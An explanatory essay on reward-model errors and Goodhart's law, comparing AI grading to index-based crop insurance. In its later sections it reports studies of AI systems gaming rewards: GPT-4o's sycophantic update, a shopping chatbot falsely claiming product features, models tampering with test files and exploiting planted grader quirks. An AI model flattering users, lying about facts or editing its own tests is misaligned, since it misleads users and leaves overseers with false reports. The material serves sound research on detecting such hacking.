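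Other studies change one thing at a time. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites an experiment in which translating the requests reduced a reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 70.29%. Replacing some words in the answers with random ones reduced it to 65.69%, although few developers will need to score such answers. Accuracy also varies by subject. *RMGAP* (2026) tested 24 reward models, and the best of those that output a single score chose correctly in 65.85% of reasoning comparisons, about 7 points below its results for chat and safety.

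Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judging models to pick the correct answer from a pair written by the same model, and varied which models wrote the answers. The weaker answering models solved 17% to 26% of a set of hard mathematics problems, and the stronger ones solved 42% to 50%. Every judge trained on the weaker models' answers did worse on the stronger models' answers.

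At least part of that drop came from the change of source rather than from strong models' mistakes being harder to spot, because judges retrained on the stronger models' answers did better on them. The retrained judges also lost little when judging the weaker models' answers. All the judges did somewhat worse on questions that were not in their training, even when the same models wrote the answers.

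### A reward model from another family

Training runs by Malik and colleagues show how much it matters whether the reward model and the policy share a base model, the model from which a developer starts training. The policy was an early version of Tulu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. It averaged 54.1 on nine tests before they trained it further with various reward models. The table leaves out three reward models that they deliberately made bad.

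| Reward model's base | Preference data | Reward model's benchmark score | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu | 49.8–60.0 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 56.4 |
| Tulu | Tulu and Skywork | 64.8–68.7 | 59.8–60.4 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 71.9–72.9 | 54.5–55.8 |
| Tulu | Skywork only | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |

With the same preference data, changing the reward model's base from Tulu to Llama Instruct lowered the policy's score by three to six points, even though both bases descend from Llama 3.1 8B. Training with one of the Llama reward models barely changed the policy's score from where it started. The drop was smaller when the reward model shared the policy's base but had learned from different requests (last row).

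The Llama reward models were better than the others at picking the best of 16 answers from the original policy, which suggests that their problems began after training had changed the policy's answers. Only three of the reward models had a different base, and all of them trained the same policy, so the size of the effect could differ with other models. Malik and colleagues repeated those runs with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and the gap remained.

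One study found that reward models slightly favour answers from their own model family. When reward models ranked eight models' answers to 977 requests, those built from Tulu, Llama or Qwen placed their own family's answers higher than other reward models did. A developer who uses a reward model to compare policies from different families can expect some bias towards policies from the reward model's own family.

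### Reweighting an audit

The overall error rate in an audit depends on its mix of tasks, which may differ from the mix in use. A developer who knows the error rate in each setting can correct for this by weighting each rate by how often that setting occurs in use.

Suppose a grader has these false-pass rates:

| Setting | False-pass rate | Share of use | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 5% | 50% | 2.5 points |
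| Medicine | 15% | 30% | 4.5 points |
| Law | 30% | 20% | 6.0 points |
| All use | | 100% | 13.0% |

An audit of coding alone would give a rate of 5%, although the true rate in use is 13%. An audit of all three fields can also give the wrong rate if its mix of fields differs from the mix in use. If 800 of 1,000 audited outputs came from coding, 100 from medicine and 100 from law, the plain average would be 8.5%. To recover the 13%, the developer weights each output by its field's share of use divided by that field's share of the audit, which is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for coding, 0.3/0.1 = 3 for medicine and 0.2/0.1 = 2 for law.

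Strictly, the weights should be each setting's share of the bad outputs, since only bad outputs can be false passes. Shares of use are the right weights only if bad outputs are equally common in every setting. If 20% of coding outputs, 40% of medical outputs and 50% of legal outputs are bad, the overall false-pass rate is 16.6%.

Reweighting also assumes that the audited cases in each setting resemble the cases that arise in use. A figure of thirty per cent may be right for contracts but wrong for immigration law, just as two farms equally far from a rain gauge can get different amounts of rain.

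Reweighting fails completely when the model is used in a setting with no audited cases, because there are no cases to reweight. If the developer has audited coding and medicine but not law, those two contribute 7 points and law could add anything from 0 to 20, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 7% to 27%. Kriging could estimate the rate for law from similar tasks, but law may differ so much from the audited cases that the estimate is nearly worthless, like the prediction for the farm more than 100 km from both stations.

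Norton and colleagues found that a nearby payout predicts better than geography, which suggests spending effort on a few real legal cases rather than on a better measure of distance. If 15 of 50 bad legal outputs passed, the estimate for law would be 30%, with a standard error of 6.5 points. Because law is a fifth of use, that would contribute only 1.3 points to the standard error of the overall rate.

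## Rewards measured too early or with an outdated rule

An audit that covers law as well as coding can still mislead because of temporal basis risk, which arises when it checks each output too soon. A contract clause may read well on the day a model drafts it but cause a dispute two years later. A similar problem arises when circumstances change after the rule is written, so that the same measurement no longer corresponds to the same loss.

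### A drought contract timed by the wheat

Drought harms wheat most between stem elongation, when the stalk starts to grow upwards, and flowering. The dates of these stages vary by year and region, but the insurer and the farmer must agree terms before the season starts, so contracts often name fixed weeks or months. Dalhaus and colleagues tried to match the insured period to the crop's growth instead. They used harvest records from 29 farms in northern Germany for 1996 to 2010 and compared three ways of dating the sensitive period.

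One contract estimated the dates from temperature. Starting from sowing on 15 October, it added up the degrees by which each day's average exceeded 3°C, ignoring any warmth above 22°C. It set the start of stem elongation at a total of 659 and flowering at 1,150. The other two contracts used reports from people who observe fields for the German weather service. One network has 1,200 observers and publishes at the end of the year, while the other has about 400 and publishes immediately. Neither records when wheat flowers, so these contracts used the emergence of the ears as the end of the period.

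Dalhaus and colleagues judged each contract by expected utility, which gives extra weight to income in bad years, and set the premium equal to the average payout. Both observer-based contracts left risk-averse farmers better off than having no insurance, with p-values from 0.005 to 0.063. A p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if the contract made no difference. The temperature contract brought no detectable benefit, with p-values above 0.5. It dated stem elongation too early, so the period it covered included an average of 109 mm of rain instead of 69 mm. The extra rain hid droughts, so farmers received fewer payouts.

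These tests show that observed dates helped, but they don't show how much. They compare observation with a poor estimate rather than with fixed calendar dates, so they are only indirect evidence against calendar periods. A developer who waits 30 days after delivery for complaints about a piece of code is using a calendar period. Counting from the day someone first runs the code on real data would be closer to what the wheat observers do.

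### Thumbs-up data and GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

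OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The checks before release had much the same weakness as the new reward. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it. These users seemed to like it, but their immediate reactions, like those used in the reward, couldn't reveal a problem that appears later. The update also did well on the standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. Some expert testers said that the model felt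 slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions.

OpenAI calls this an early assessment and doesn't say how much each change contributed. Timing was only part of the problem, because a thumbs-up records whether somebody liked an answer, not whether it was good for them. The testers' unease also shows that part of the fault was visible at once. But some users might have given a different rating a month later, after acting on the advice.

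### Asking raters after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested what happens when raters learn the outcome before giving their ratings. Their main setting was an online shop where a customer who needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, asks a chatbot about three products. Only the chatbot can see the full product details.

The customer's result, or utility, is −1 for buying a product without the feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a product with the feature, it is the price of the cheapest such product divided by the price paid. A customer who pays $1,500 for a television with the feature when the cheapest one costs $1,200 therefore gets 0.8.

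During training, a language model played both the customer and the rater. In one version, it rated the chatbot right after the conversation. In the other, which Liang and colleagues call hindsight simulation, it chose whether to buy, learned from a simulation whether the product met the customer's need, and then gave its rating.

A chatbot built on Llama-2-7B and trained on immediate ratings learned to claim features that the products lacked. Its satisfaction rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the customers' average utility was −0.71. Training on ratings given in hindsight instead led to a lower satisfaction rating, 0.41, but a higher average utility, 0.18.

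Liang and colleagues then tested chatbots built on a newer model, Llama-3-8B, with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Each participant rated the chatbot twice, before and after learning whether the purchase met the need.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | Average utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
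| Ratings with hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first rating would see almost no difference between the chatbots, and would slightly prefer the one that misled people. The participants were shopping for needs the researchers had assigned them, so regret here means wanting to return a pretend purchase.

The simulation did not have to be very accurate. When the chatbot's own small model simulated the outcomes for Llama-2-7B, utility still reached 0.12. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so a false claim can't improve it.

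The shop is an easy case, though, because the facts that decide the outcome already exist when the customer gives the first rating. A developer could have shown the rater the product details instead of running a simulation. For a contract clause that may end up in court, nobody has those facts yet. The simulator would have to predict them, and training would reinforce whatever it wrongly predicted would turn out well. Liang and colleagues accept that longer chains of events will need more adaptive simulations.

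They also give a limit on the error from stopping early. Suppose each period's result counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is below 1. If the rater sees the results up to period N, the unseen part can change the comparison between two policies by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest result per period − lowest) / (1 − γ)

If weekly results lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the total discounted results of two policies can differ by at most 10. Observing results through week 10 leaves at most 3.1 of that difference unseen, and observing them through week 40 leaves at most 0.13. If γ is 0.99, the totals can differ by up to 100, and up to 66 of that can still be unseen after week 40. The formula doesn't determine which γ a developer should choose, and choosing a low one assumes that late harm hardly matters.

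### A reward for getting halfway

Developers often deal with a late outcome by rewarding progress towards it. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show how badly this can go wrong, using an example with three states: a start, a halfway point and a goal. Each step at the start gives a reward of 0, each step at the halfway point gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives a large reward. The agent always returns from the goal to the start. Its attempts to leave the start only occasionally succeed. At the halfway point, it can move on to the goal or stay.

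Suppose the goal is worth 100 and each attempt to leave the start has a 1 in 50 chance of success. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 50 steps at the start, one halfway and one at the goal. It loses 1 at the halfway point and gains 100 at the goal, so it earns 99 over these 52 steps, or 1.90 per step. An agent that stays at the halfway point earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

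Now suppose the developer gives 5 for each step at the halfway point, to encourage progress.

| Policy | True average per step | Average under the developer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 99/52 = 1.90 | 105/52 = 2.02 |
| Stay halfway | −1 | 5 |

The best policy under this reward is to stay at the halfway point forever, because going on to the goal means another long wait at the start. Any halfway reward above 1.96, less than 2% of the reward for the goal, has this effect. But if the wait averaged only 15 steps, moving on would earn 105/17 = 6.2 per step, so the halfway reward of 5 would do no harm.

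A reward model can make the same mistake without anyone choosing to reward progress. People prefer an agent at the halfway point to one at the start because the goal is within reach, even though being halfway is undesirable in itself. The usual training method turns this preference into a reward for being halfway.

Marklund and colleagues prove that if raters compare single moves and judge future prospects perfectly, the learned reward equals those prospects. With the numbers above and the start set to 0, the learned reward would be 95.2 for the halfway point and 98.1 for the goal. Even a mix of 96% true reward and 4% prospects would keep the agent at the halfway point.

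In an experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder. In a hypothetical example, an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder is rewarded whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. Because patients who recover leave, the therapist could earn more reward by never asking them to resist for longer.

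The proof covers only the three-state example. The danger arises when an agent can rarely reach the goal but can occupy a halfway state repeatedly, so it is greater for an agent that works for weeks than for a model that writes one date function. Marklund and colleagues mention a remedy that Ng and colleagues published in 1999, which in effect rewards the agent for reaching a state closer to the goal and takes that reward back when the agent leaves the state. In the example, the agent would get 5 on reaching the halfway point and lose 5 on leaving it. Staying there would earn nothing extra, and the two averages would return to 1.90 and −1.

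### Malawi's maize

A rule can also become outdated within a few years if the period it should measure changes. Malawi paid the African Union's disaster insurer $4.7 million for drought cover for its 2015–16 growing season, with a maximum payout of $30 million, according to e-Pact's *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity (ARC)* (2017).

The index came from a computer model that uses satellite rainfall to estimate whether a typical crop got enough water. The model then converts any shortfall into the number of people affected and the cost of helping them. In *The wrong model for resilience*, a critical account for the charity ActionAid, Reeves (2017) puts the payout threshold at 1.39 million people, or $58.58 million.

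Heavy rain fell that season, separated by long dry spells. Malawi's president declared an emergency in April 2016, and in May the government and aid agencies estimated that 6.5 million people needed food. The insurer used a model that estimated 20,594 people were affected by drought, so Malawi received no payout.

The insurer investigated, and African Risk Capacity (2016) reports that the satellite rainfall data agreed with ground measurements and that the model had worked as designed. But Malawi's version was set up for maize that takes 120 to 140 days to mature, and surveys found that many farmers had switched to maize that takes 90. The faster maize had less time than the model assumed to recover from a dry spell when rain returned. Correcting the crop raised the estimate to about 2 million people, according to Reeves. An amended policy then paid about $8.1 million, which arrived in January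 2017. Malawi had planned to receive any payout in May 2016 and begin distributing food by August.

The government itself had encouraged the switch. According to e-Pact, the government expected a dry year, advised farmers to plant fast-maturing maize and provided seed to about 1.8 million people. As the buyer of the insurance, it had changed its exposure without changing the index. Reeves adds that the insurer suggested the mistake arose because it had concentrated on matching the results of past droughts instead of current farming. Testing a rule on old data can't reveal that people have since changed what they do.

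e-Pact found the maize to be a convincing contributing factor in the failure but could not confirm that it was the full explanation. One survey found low yields for both fast- and slow-maturing maize, and the model left out the unusually high temperatures. The remaining difference between 2 million and 6.5 million does not show that the corrected model was wrong, because the larger figure includes people who were hungry for other reasons, such as earlier floods. As with Angela's insurance, the model's accuracy depends on whether it is judged against drought or hunger.

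### Answer keys that go out of date

Graders contain similar assumptions about the world. A list of reference answers from 2021 that names Elizabeth II as the British monarch has been wrong since September 2022. A test written in 2024 might also check that a function rejects 1 January 2026 as a future date. Since that day, a correct function has failed the test, while one that rejects every date after 2025 still passes.

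An outdated reference answer is worse for training than a random mistake. If the answer key names a former monarch and a policy sometimes gives the old name and sometimes the new one, the grader marks every old answer correct and every new one wrong. Youden's index for that choice is −1, and training makes the old answer more likely. If 50 of 1,000 reference answers are outdated in this way, the key is still 95% correct, but that figure doesn't show that training reinforces false answers on those 50 questions. A newer model that gives the current answers would also score lower on them than an older model that gives the outdated ones.

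The meaning of a score can change even when every answer stays correct, as it did when SWE-bench Verified's problems entered training data.

Some of these errors are easy to prevent. The programmer can have the test calculate a future date from today's date, and the developer can store a source and a date with each reference answer. After correcting an answer, the developer can rescore saved outputs in minutes. Rescoring doesn't undo any training on the old answer, so the policy may need further training.

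### Choosing when to measure

A developer can start by listing when each sign of success or failure becomes visible. For a code change, the unit tests finish within a minute, a reviewer may respond in two days, and users may report faults over several months. The developer can then follow a sample of outputs until the outcome is reasonably clear, and check how well each earlier measurement predicted it.

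Suppose a developer follows 1,000 code changes for 90 days and counts a change as good if nobody has found a serious fault by then. In this invented example, 700 are good and 300 are faulty.

| Measurement | Available after | Faulty changes passed | Good changes refused | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | 1 minute | 90 of 300 | 35 of 700 | 0.65 |
| Reviewer's verdict | 2 days | 60 of 300 | 70 of 700 | 0.70 |
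| No fault reported in the first week | 7 days | 30 of 300 | 0 of 700 | 0.90 |
| No fault reported in 90 days | 90 days | 0 of 300 | 0 of 700 | 1.00 |

Scoring after a minute instead of a week lowers Youden's index by 0.25 and triples the number of false passes. Waiting for the reviewer barely improves the index. The zeros in the last row follow from the definition of a good change. Under that definition, a change with a fault that appears only in the next leap year would still count as a success.

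Delayed scores slow training most when each round has to wait for the scores from the one before. Over 1,000 such rounds, a one-minute delay adds about 17 hours in total, and a one-week delay adds about 19 years. Few developers could use a measurement that takes a week directly, even though it is much more accurate.

Extra attempts can make up for some of the lost accuracy. If errors are random, the difference in average score between two policies shrinks in proportion to Youden's index, so the number of attempts needed to detect it grows roughly with the inverse square of the index. The unit tests would need about (0.90/0.65)² = 1.9 times as many attempts as the weekly measurement, which is worthwhile because each takes only one minute.

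More attempts don't help if the errors have a common cause. If most of the 90 faulty changes fail for users in another time zone, the tests will miss that fault however many attempts the policy makes. The developer should then use the late reports to write a test for it, or train a reward model to predict such reports from the code. Either one improves the fast score without making each round of training wait for the slow outcome. By the time the reports arrive, however, the policy may be producing different code. Singh and colleagues' judges did worse on answers from models stronger than the ones they had learned from, so the developer needs to keep tracking the outcomes of new samples.

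The wheat study somewhat supports accepting a rougher measurement that arrives sooner. Dalhaus and colleagues found no significant difference between contracts based on the 400 fast observers and those based on the 1,200 slow ones, and they preferred the fast network because farmers need their money promptly. With only 29 farms, they could have missed a moderate difference. A delay is easier to justify when the early measurement misses the most harmful outcomes, or when the developer is deciding whether to release a model and has to wait only once.

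Finally, each assumption in the rule needs a review date. Answers about who holds an office may need checking every month, and software tests whenever a new version of the language comes out, while the boiling point of water doesn't need rechecking. Known changes, such as new advice to users, should prompt an earlier review, and monitoring for drift can catch some unknown ones. In Malawi, the survey after the failed harvest found that farmers had been switching to faster-maturing maize over four seasons, so a survey before the government bought the policy could have caught the change.

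## When the trained model acts on its own measure

Malawi's farmers changed the maize they planted, but they had no influence over the rainfall that the satellite recorded. An index contract avoids moral hazard, the temptation to be careless once insured, only while the buyer cannot influence the index. A model in training always influences its own score, because the score depends on what the model writes.

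### Rain gauges in Colorado

Buyers occasionally tamper with a weather index. The US government funds crop insurance that pays when an area receives less rain than usual. *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*, a 2024 announcement from the federal prosecutor's office in Colorado, describes one case. Between July 2016 and June 2017, two men covered some rain gauges with farm equipment and damaged others, so that the records showed less rain than had fallen. Both pleaded guilty. One was sentenced to two months in prison and the other to six, and together they had to pay $3.1 million in restitution and $3.5 million to settle civil claims.

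An insurer can leave most of this problem to the courts, because tampering with a gauge takes a deliberate plan, leaves physical evidence, and produces readings that neighbouring gauges may contradict. Training can lead a model to exploit its measure without any plan to do so, as with the list of test answers in the date example.

### Five thousand farmers in a zone

Farmers have more influence over the index when it is their area's average harvest, especially in a small zone. In *The Market Potential for Area–Yield Crop Insurance*, Shenoy and Korb estimated how large a zone can be before area-yield insurance for maize in Ghana loses its advantage over rainfall insurance.

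Like Stigler and Lobell, Shenoy and Korb measured basis risk as the share of variation left uninsured. They used six years of harvests from 138 districts to model how good and bad years spread across the country, then used the model to compare the average harvest of a zone with the harvest in each 9 km square inside it. Harvests more than 27 km apart were almost unrelated, so insurance based on the zone average left less basis risk than rainfall insurance only in zones of up to 34 km by 34 km, which contain about 5,000 maize-growing households. Drawing a separate zone around each square raised the limit to about 7,000 households. Shenoy and Korb think so many farmers would find it hard to collude, but leave insurers to decide how much manipulation they can tolerate.

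The limit of 5,000 is probably too strict. Shenoy and Korb report a correlation of about 0.33 between rainfall and harvests and conclude that rainfall insurance has a basis risk of 0.67. Under their own definition, the insured share is the square of the correlation, or 0.11, so the basis risk is 0.89. An insured share of 0.11 agrees with the 10% to 12% that Stigler and Lobell found for weather indices in Kenya. With rainfall insurance covering this little, somewhat larger zones would also outperform it.

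The protection comes from the number of farmers, whatever the exact limit. If one of 5,000 equal farmers lets a whole crop fail, the zone's average yield falls by 0.02%. In AI training, a single policy produces all the outputs that the grader scores, as if one farmer owned every field in the zone.

### The hedge ratio as the first step of training

The effect of this influence depends on how far training moves the policy. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of the new policy from the old one:

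KL divergence = sum over all outputs of new probability × ln(new probability / old probability)

The KL divergence is 0 if the policy has not changed. If a policy used to give each of two answers half the time and now gives one of them 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms.

Many training methods aim to maximise the average score minus a penalty of λ times the KL divergence. For a given request, the optimal policy gives each output its old probability multiplied by exp(score/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is called tilting the policy towards the score, and a smaller λ tilts it further.

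Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a useful fact about tilting. The change in the average of any quantity equals its covariance, under the old policy, with the multiplier exp(score/λ) divided by the multiplier's average. When λ is large, the multiplier is close to 1 + score/λ, so

rise in average outcome ≈ covariance of outcome and score / λ

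rise in average score ≈ variance of score / λ

Dividing one by the other removes λ:

rise in outcome / rise in score ≈ covariance of outcome and score / variance of score

The right-hand side is the hedge ratio, which here is the real improvement per point of score at the start of training. The link to insurance is an inference from the theorem, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not derive for that purpose.

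The invented grader from earlier passed 630 of 1,000 outputs. Of the 1,000, 600 were good, and 570 of those passed. The covariance between passing and being good is 0.57 − 0.60 × 0.63 = 0.192, and the variance of the score is 0.63 × 0.37 = 0.233, so the hedge ratio is 0.82. The first percentage-point increase in the pass rate therefore raises the share of good outputs by 0.82 percentage points. With a pass-or-fail grader, this ratio is positive whenever Youden's index is positive.

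Training changes the outputs, so a ratio that is good at the start may not stay good at later steps. Both the covariance and the variance have to be measured again on the new policy.

### What the preference residual costs

Monteiro Paes and colleagues call the score minus the true reward the preference residual. It is the gap used earlier, outcome minus score, with the sign reversed, so a false pass has a positive residual. Their proposition on the cost of a proxy compares two ideally tilted policies with the same λ, one trained on the true reward and the other on the score. The loss in average true reward is

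covariance of the true reward and W × (1 − R)

W = exp(true reward/λ) / its average under the old policy

R = exp(residual/λ) / its average under the policy trained on the true reward

The covariance is again calculated under the old policy. If every output for a request has the same residual, R is 1 and the loss is zero. The loss comes from residuals that differ between outputs. Each residual enters through the factor exp(residual/λ), so halving λ squares that factor.

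This can take effect suddenly, as an invented case shows. Almost half of a policy's answers are useless and score 0. An equal share are useful, and each of these is worth 1 and scores 1. The remaining one in 10,000 is useless but scores 5 because it exploits a fault in the grader. The hedge ratio is 0.99, which is nearly perfect.

| λ | Useful answers | Answers that exploit the fault | Average score |
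|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.8% | 0.76 |
| 2/3 | 77% | 6% | 1.08 |
| 1/2 | 58% | 34% | 2.30 |
| 1/3 | 3% | 97% | 4.87 |

The score rises with each row of the table, while the share of useful answers peaks and then collapses. An audit of 1,000 answers before training would have a 90% chance of containing no example of the fault. The hedge ratio alone isn't enough to decide where a developer should stop.

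### The invented grader after training

Suppose the developer now trains the policy on the unit tests and pays programmers to judge another 1,000 attempts.

| | Fails the tests | Passes the tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good output | 20 | 670 | 690 |
| Bad output | 50 | 260 | 310 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

The score has risen from 63% to 93%, but the share of good outputs has risen only from 60% to 69%. Although no one has edited the tests, they have become much worse at distinguishing good outputs from bad ones. They now pass 84% of bad outputs instead of 15%, and Youden's index has fallen from 0.80 to 0.13.

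The 24-point gap between score and outcome can be split into two parts using the old audit. Before training, 90.5% of passing outputs and 8.1% of failing outputs were good. If those rates had held, the 930 passes and 70 fails would have included about 847 good outputs, or 85%. About 8 points of the gap would therefore have existed at the old rates, and the other 16 come from the change in those rates. The hedge ratio also gives 85% (60 + 0.82 × 30), because tilting towards a pass-or-fail score makes every passing output for a request more likely by the same factor, so the mix of good and bad outputs among them stays the same.

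About 8 points of the gap, from 93 to 85, come from selecting on a score that was imperfect from the start. The other 16 points, from 85 to 69, come from new ways of passing without doing the task.

Some of the 16 points could come from old tricks that were rare across the whole set, rather than from new ones. The calculation treats all 1,000 attempts as answers to one request, whereas training compares attempts at the same request. On a very hard request, the policy might never write working code but occasionally pass by using a trick. Training will then favour the trick on that request, because nothing else earns a reward.

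Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the loss as growing exponentially with the size of the errors and with 1/λ. The weight on each error does grow exponentially, but the total loss can't when rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the invented example, an ideal tilt to a 93% score needs a λ of about 0.49. Training on the true outcome with that λ would give 92% good outputs, compared with 85% from training on the tests, a loss of 7 points. Even with λ close to zero, the loss would only approach 9.5 points, the share of original passes that were bad. Most of the damage in the example comes from effects outside this ideal calculation.

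### Kinds of Goodhart's law

Economists and AI researchers call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways it can happen.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of selecting on a noisy measure. The outputs with the highest scores tend to be good, but their scores also tend to contain errors in their favor, so their true quality is lower than their scores suggest. This effect accounts for the 8 points. Manheim and Garrabrant regard it as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

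In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the measure into a range where it no longer tracks the goal. For example, an instrument that reads too low in winds above its design limit would make a wind insurance contract unreliable in the severe storms it most needs to cover. The equivalent in training is a policy that moves towards kinds of code the tests never judged well.

Causal Goodhart happens when an intervention changes the relationship between the measure and the goal. For example, someone who builds many windmills in an area because it is windy may slow the wind there. In the simplest case, the intervention sets the measure directly, as when a policy edits the tests that grade it.

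Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with goals of its own. Examples include the Colorado farmers and the people who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones, in a story about colonial India that Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly legendary. A trained policy fits only loosely. The reward works like the bounty, but training can produce the behaviour without the policy having any prior wish to deceive the developer.

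The table can't show whether the 16 points are extremal, causal or adversarial, so someone has to read the 260 bad outputs that passed. If the policy has drifted into unfamiliar code, the tests need to cover more cases, but if it has changed the tests, the developer first has to block the policy's access to them.

Finding a score that never misleads is close to impossible. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems that Skalse and colleagues published in 2022. They call a score unhackable if no change of policy raises the score while lowering the true reward. If policies can vary continuously in every direction, the only unhackable scores are those that are the same for every policy and those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. If there are finitely many policies, an imperfect but unhackable score nearly always exists. The second theorem offers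 some reassurance to a developer who uses a benchmark to choose between five finished models, but training searches through far more than five policies.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Regressional Goodhart is usually mild because more selection still brings some real improvement, but that depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose the true quality of outputs follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the score is quality plus an independent error. If the error follows the same bell curve, an output that scores 10 has an expected quality of 5, and one that scores 20 has an expected quality of 10.

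A heavy-tailed error is usually small but occasionally enormous. If the error follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard example, an output that scores 10 has an expected quality of about 0.4, and one that scores 20 has an expected quality of about 0.2. When the error follows a bell curve, a very high score requires both good quality and a favorable error. With heavy tails, a single huge error is a far more likely explanation, so selecting for higher scores eventually yields outputs of average quality.

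Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of this result and show that a KL penalty doesn't prevent it. A policy can raise its average score by 10 if it produces outputs that score a million once in every 100,000 attempts. If the probability of such a high score falls with the cube of the score, the old policy produced these outputs with probability around 10⁻¹⁸, and the change adds only about 0.0003 nats of KL divergence. If scores followed a bell curve, it would add about 5 million nats. With heavy tails, a policy can therefore get an enormous score while staying very close to the old policy, and with no gain in quality.

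The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seem safe from this. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 outputs from a chat model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. The researchers also searched for strange texts with very high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have added 13 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. They tested only two fairly small reward models and warn that later ones may behave differently.

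Limiting the range of the score also rules out heavy tails, and a pass-or-fail score has only two possible values. But the reassuring theorems assume that errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that this holds in practice. The grader in the invented example gave only 0 or 1 and still ended up passing 260 bad outputs.

### Planted faults and leaked cheating

Reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without achieving the intended outcome, is easiest to measure when researchers know the true reward. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) ensured this by deliberately adding a flaw to the reward. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, with an AI judge and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen quirk. The quirks were certain words, phrases of blessing,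 praise for the answer itself and a particular format. They tested each quirk on general instructions and on health questions.

The policy learned to exploit the quirk in six of the eight settings, beginning between step 68 and step 478 of training. The score with the bonus kept rising, while the judge's score without it levelled off or fell. Exploiting the quirk also hurt performance on HealthBench, a test of medical answers.

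| Qwen3-4B | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 42.8 |
| Trained with no planted quirk | 47.4 |
| Trained with a bonus for certain words | 44.4 |
| Trained with a bonus for blessings | 43.2 |
| Trained with a bonus for self-praise | 36.1 |

Two of the quirks cancelled most of the benefit of training, and self-praise left the model worse than before. The model learned a quirk sooner when the quirk already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones. Such quirks also make the score look more accurate at the start, which is a problem for anyone who relies on the hedge ratio. With only six cases, though, the pattern is tentative.

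*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied a more direct form of hacking. The task was an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model received the puzzle and its tests as two files and could change both, so it could pass the tests by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the files. Training rewarded the model for passing the tests, and the researchers separately checked each answer against the original puzzle.

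Khalifa and colleagues also tried giving the models worked examples before this training. The examples came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes tampered when it couldn't find a solution. They kept every example that passed the tests, as developers commonly do, and 1.2% of those involved cheating. The models still hardly ever cheated after learning from these examples. Reward training then brought out the cheating, in some cases within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles. Some models stopped using correct methods they already had.

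The behaviour also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, the share of the same model's apparently successful solutions that were written just to pass the visible tests rose from 3% to 38%. An AI monitor classified the solutions, and its agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial.

### Hacking outside the laboratory

Experiments with planted faults and editable tests show what can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary training. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined solutions that developers had already used to train a public coding model, all of which had passed their tests. Rajan ran 873 of them alongside the correct fix, and 19.4% behaved differently on a case described in the task. Many of those differences were harmless, but an AI reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong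 fixes. The figure for a second training set was 5.4%. No person checked the verdicts, and two AI reviewers disagreed on about a fifth of the disputed cases.

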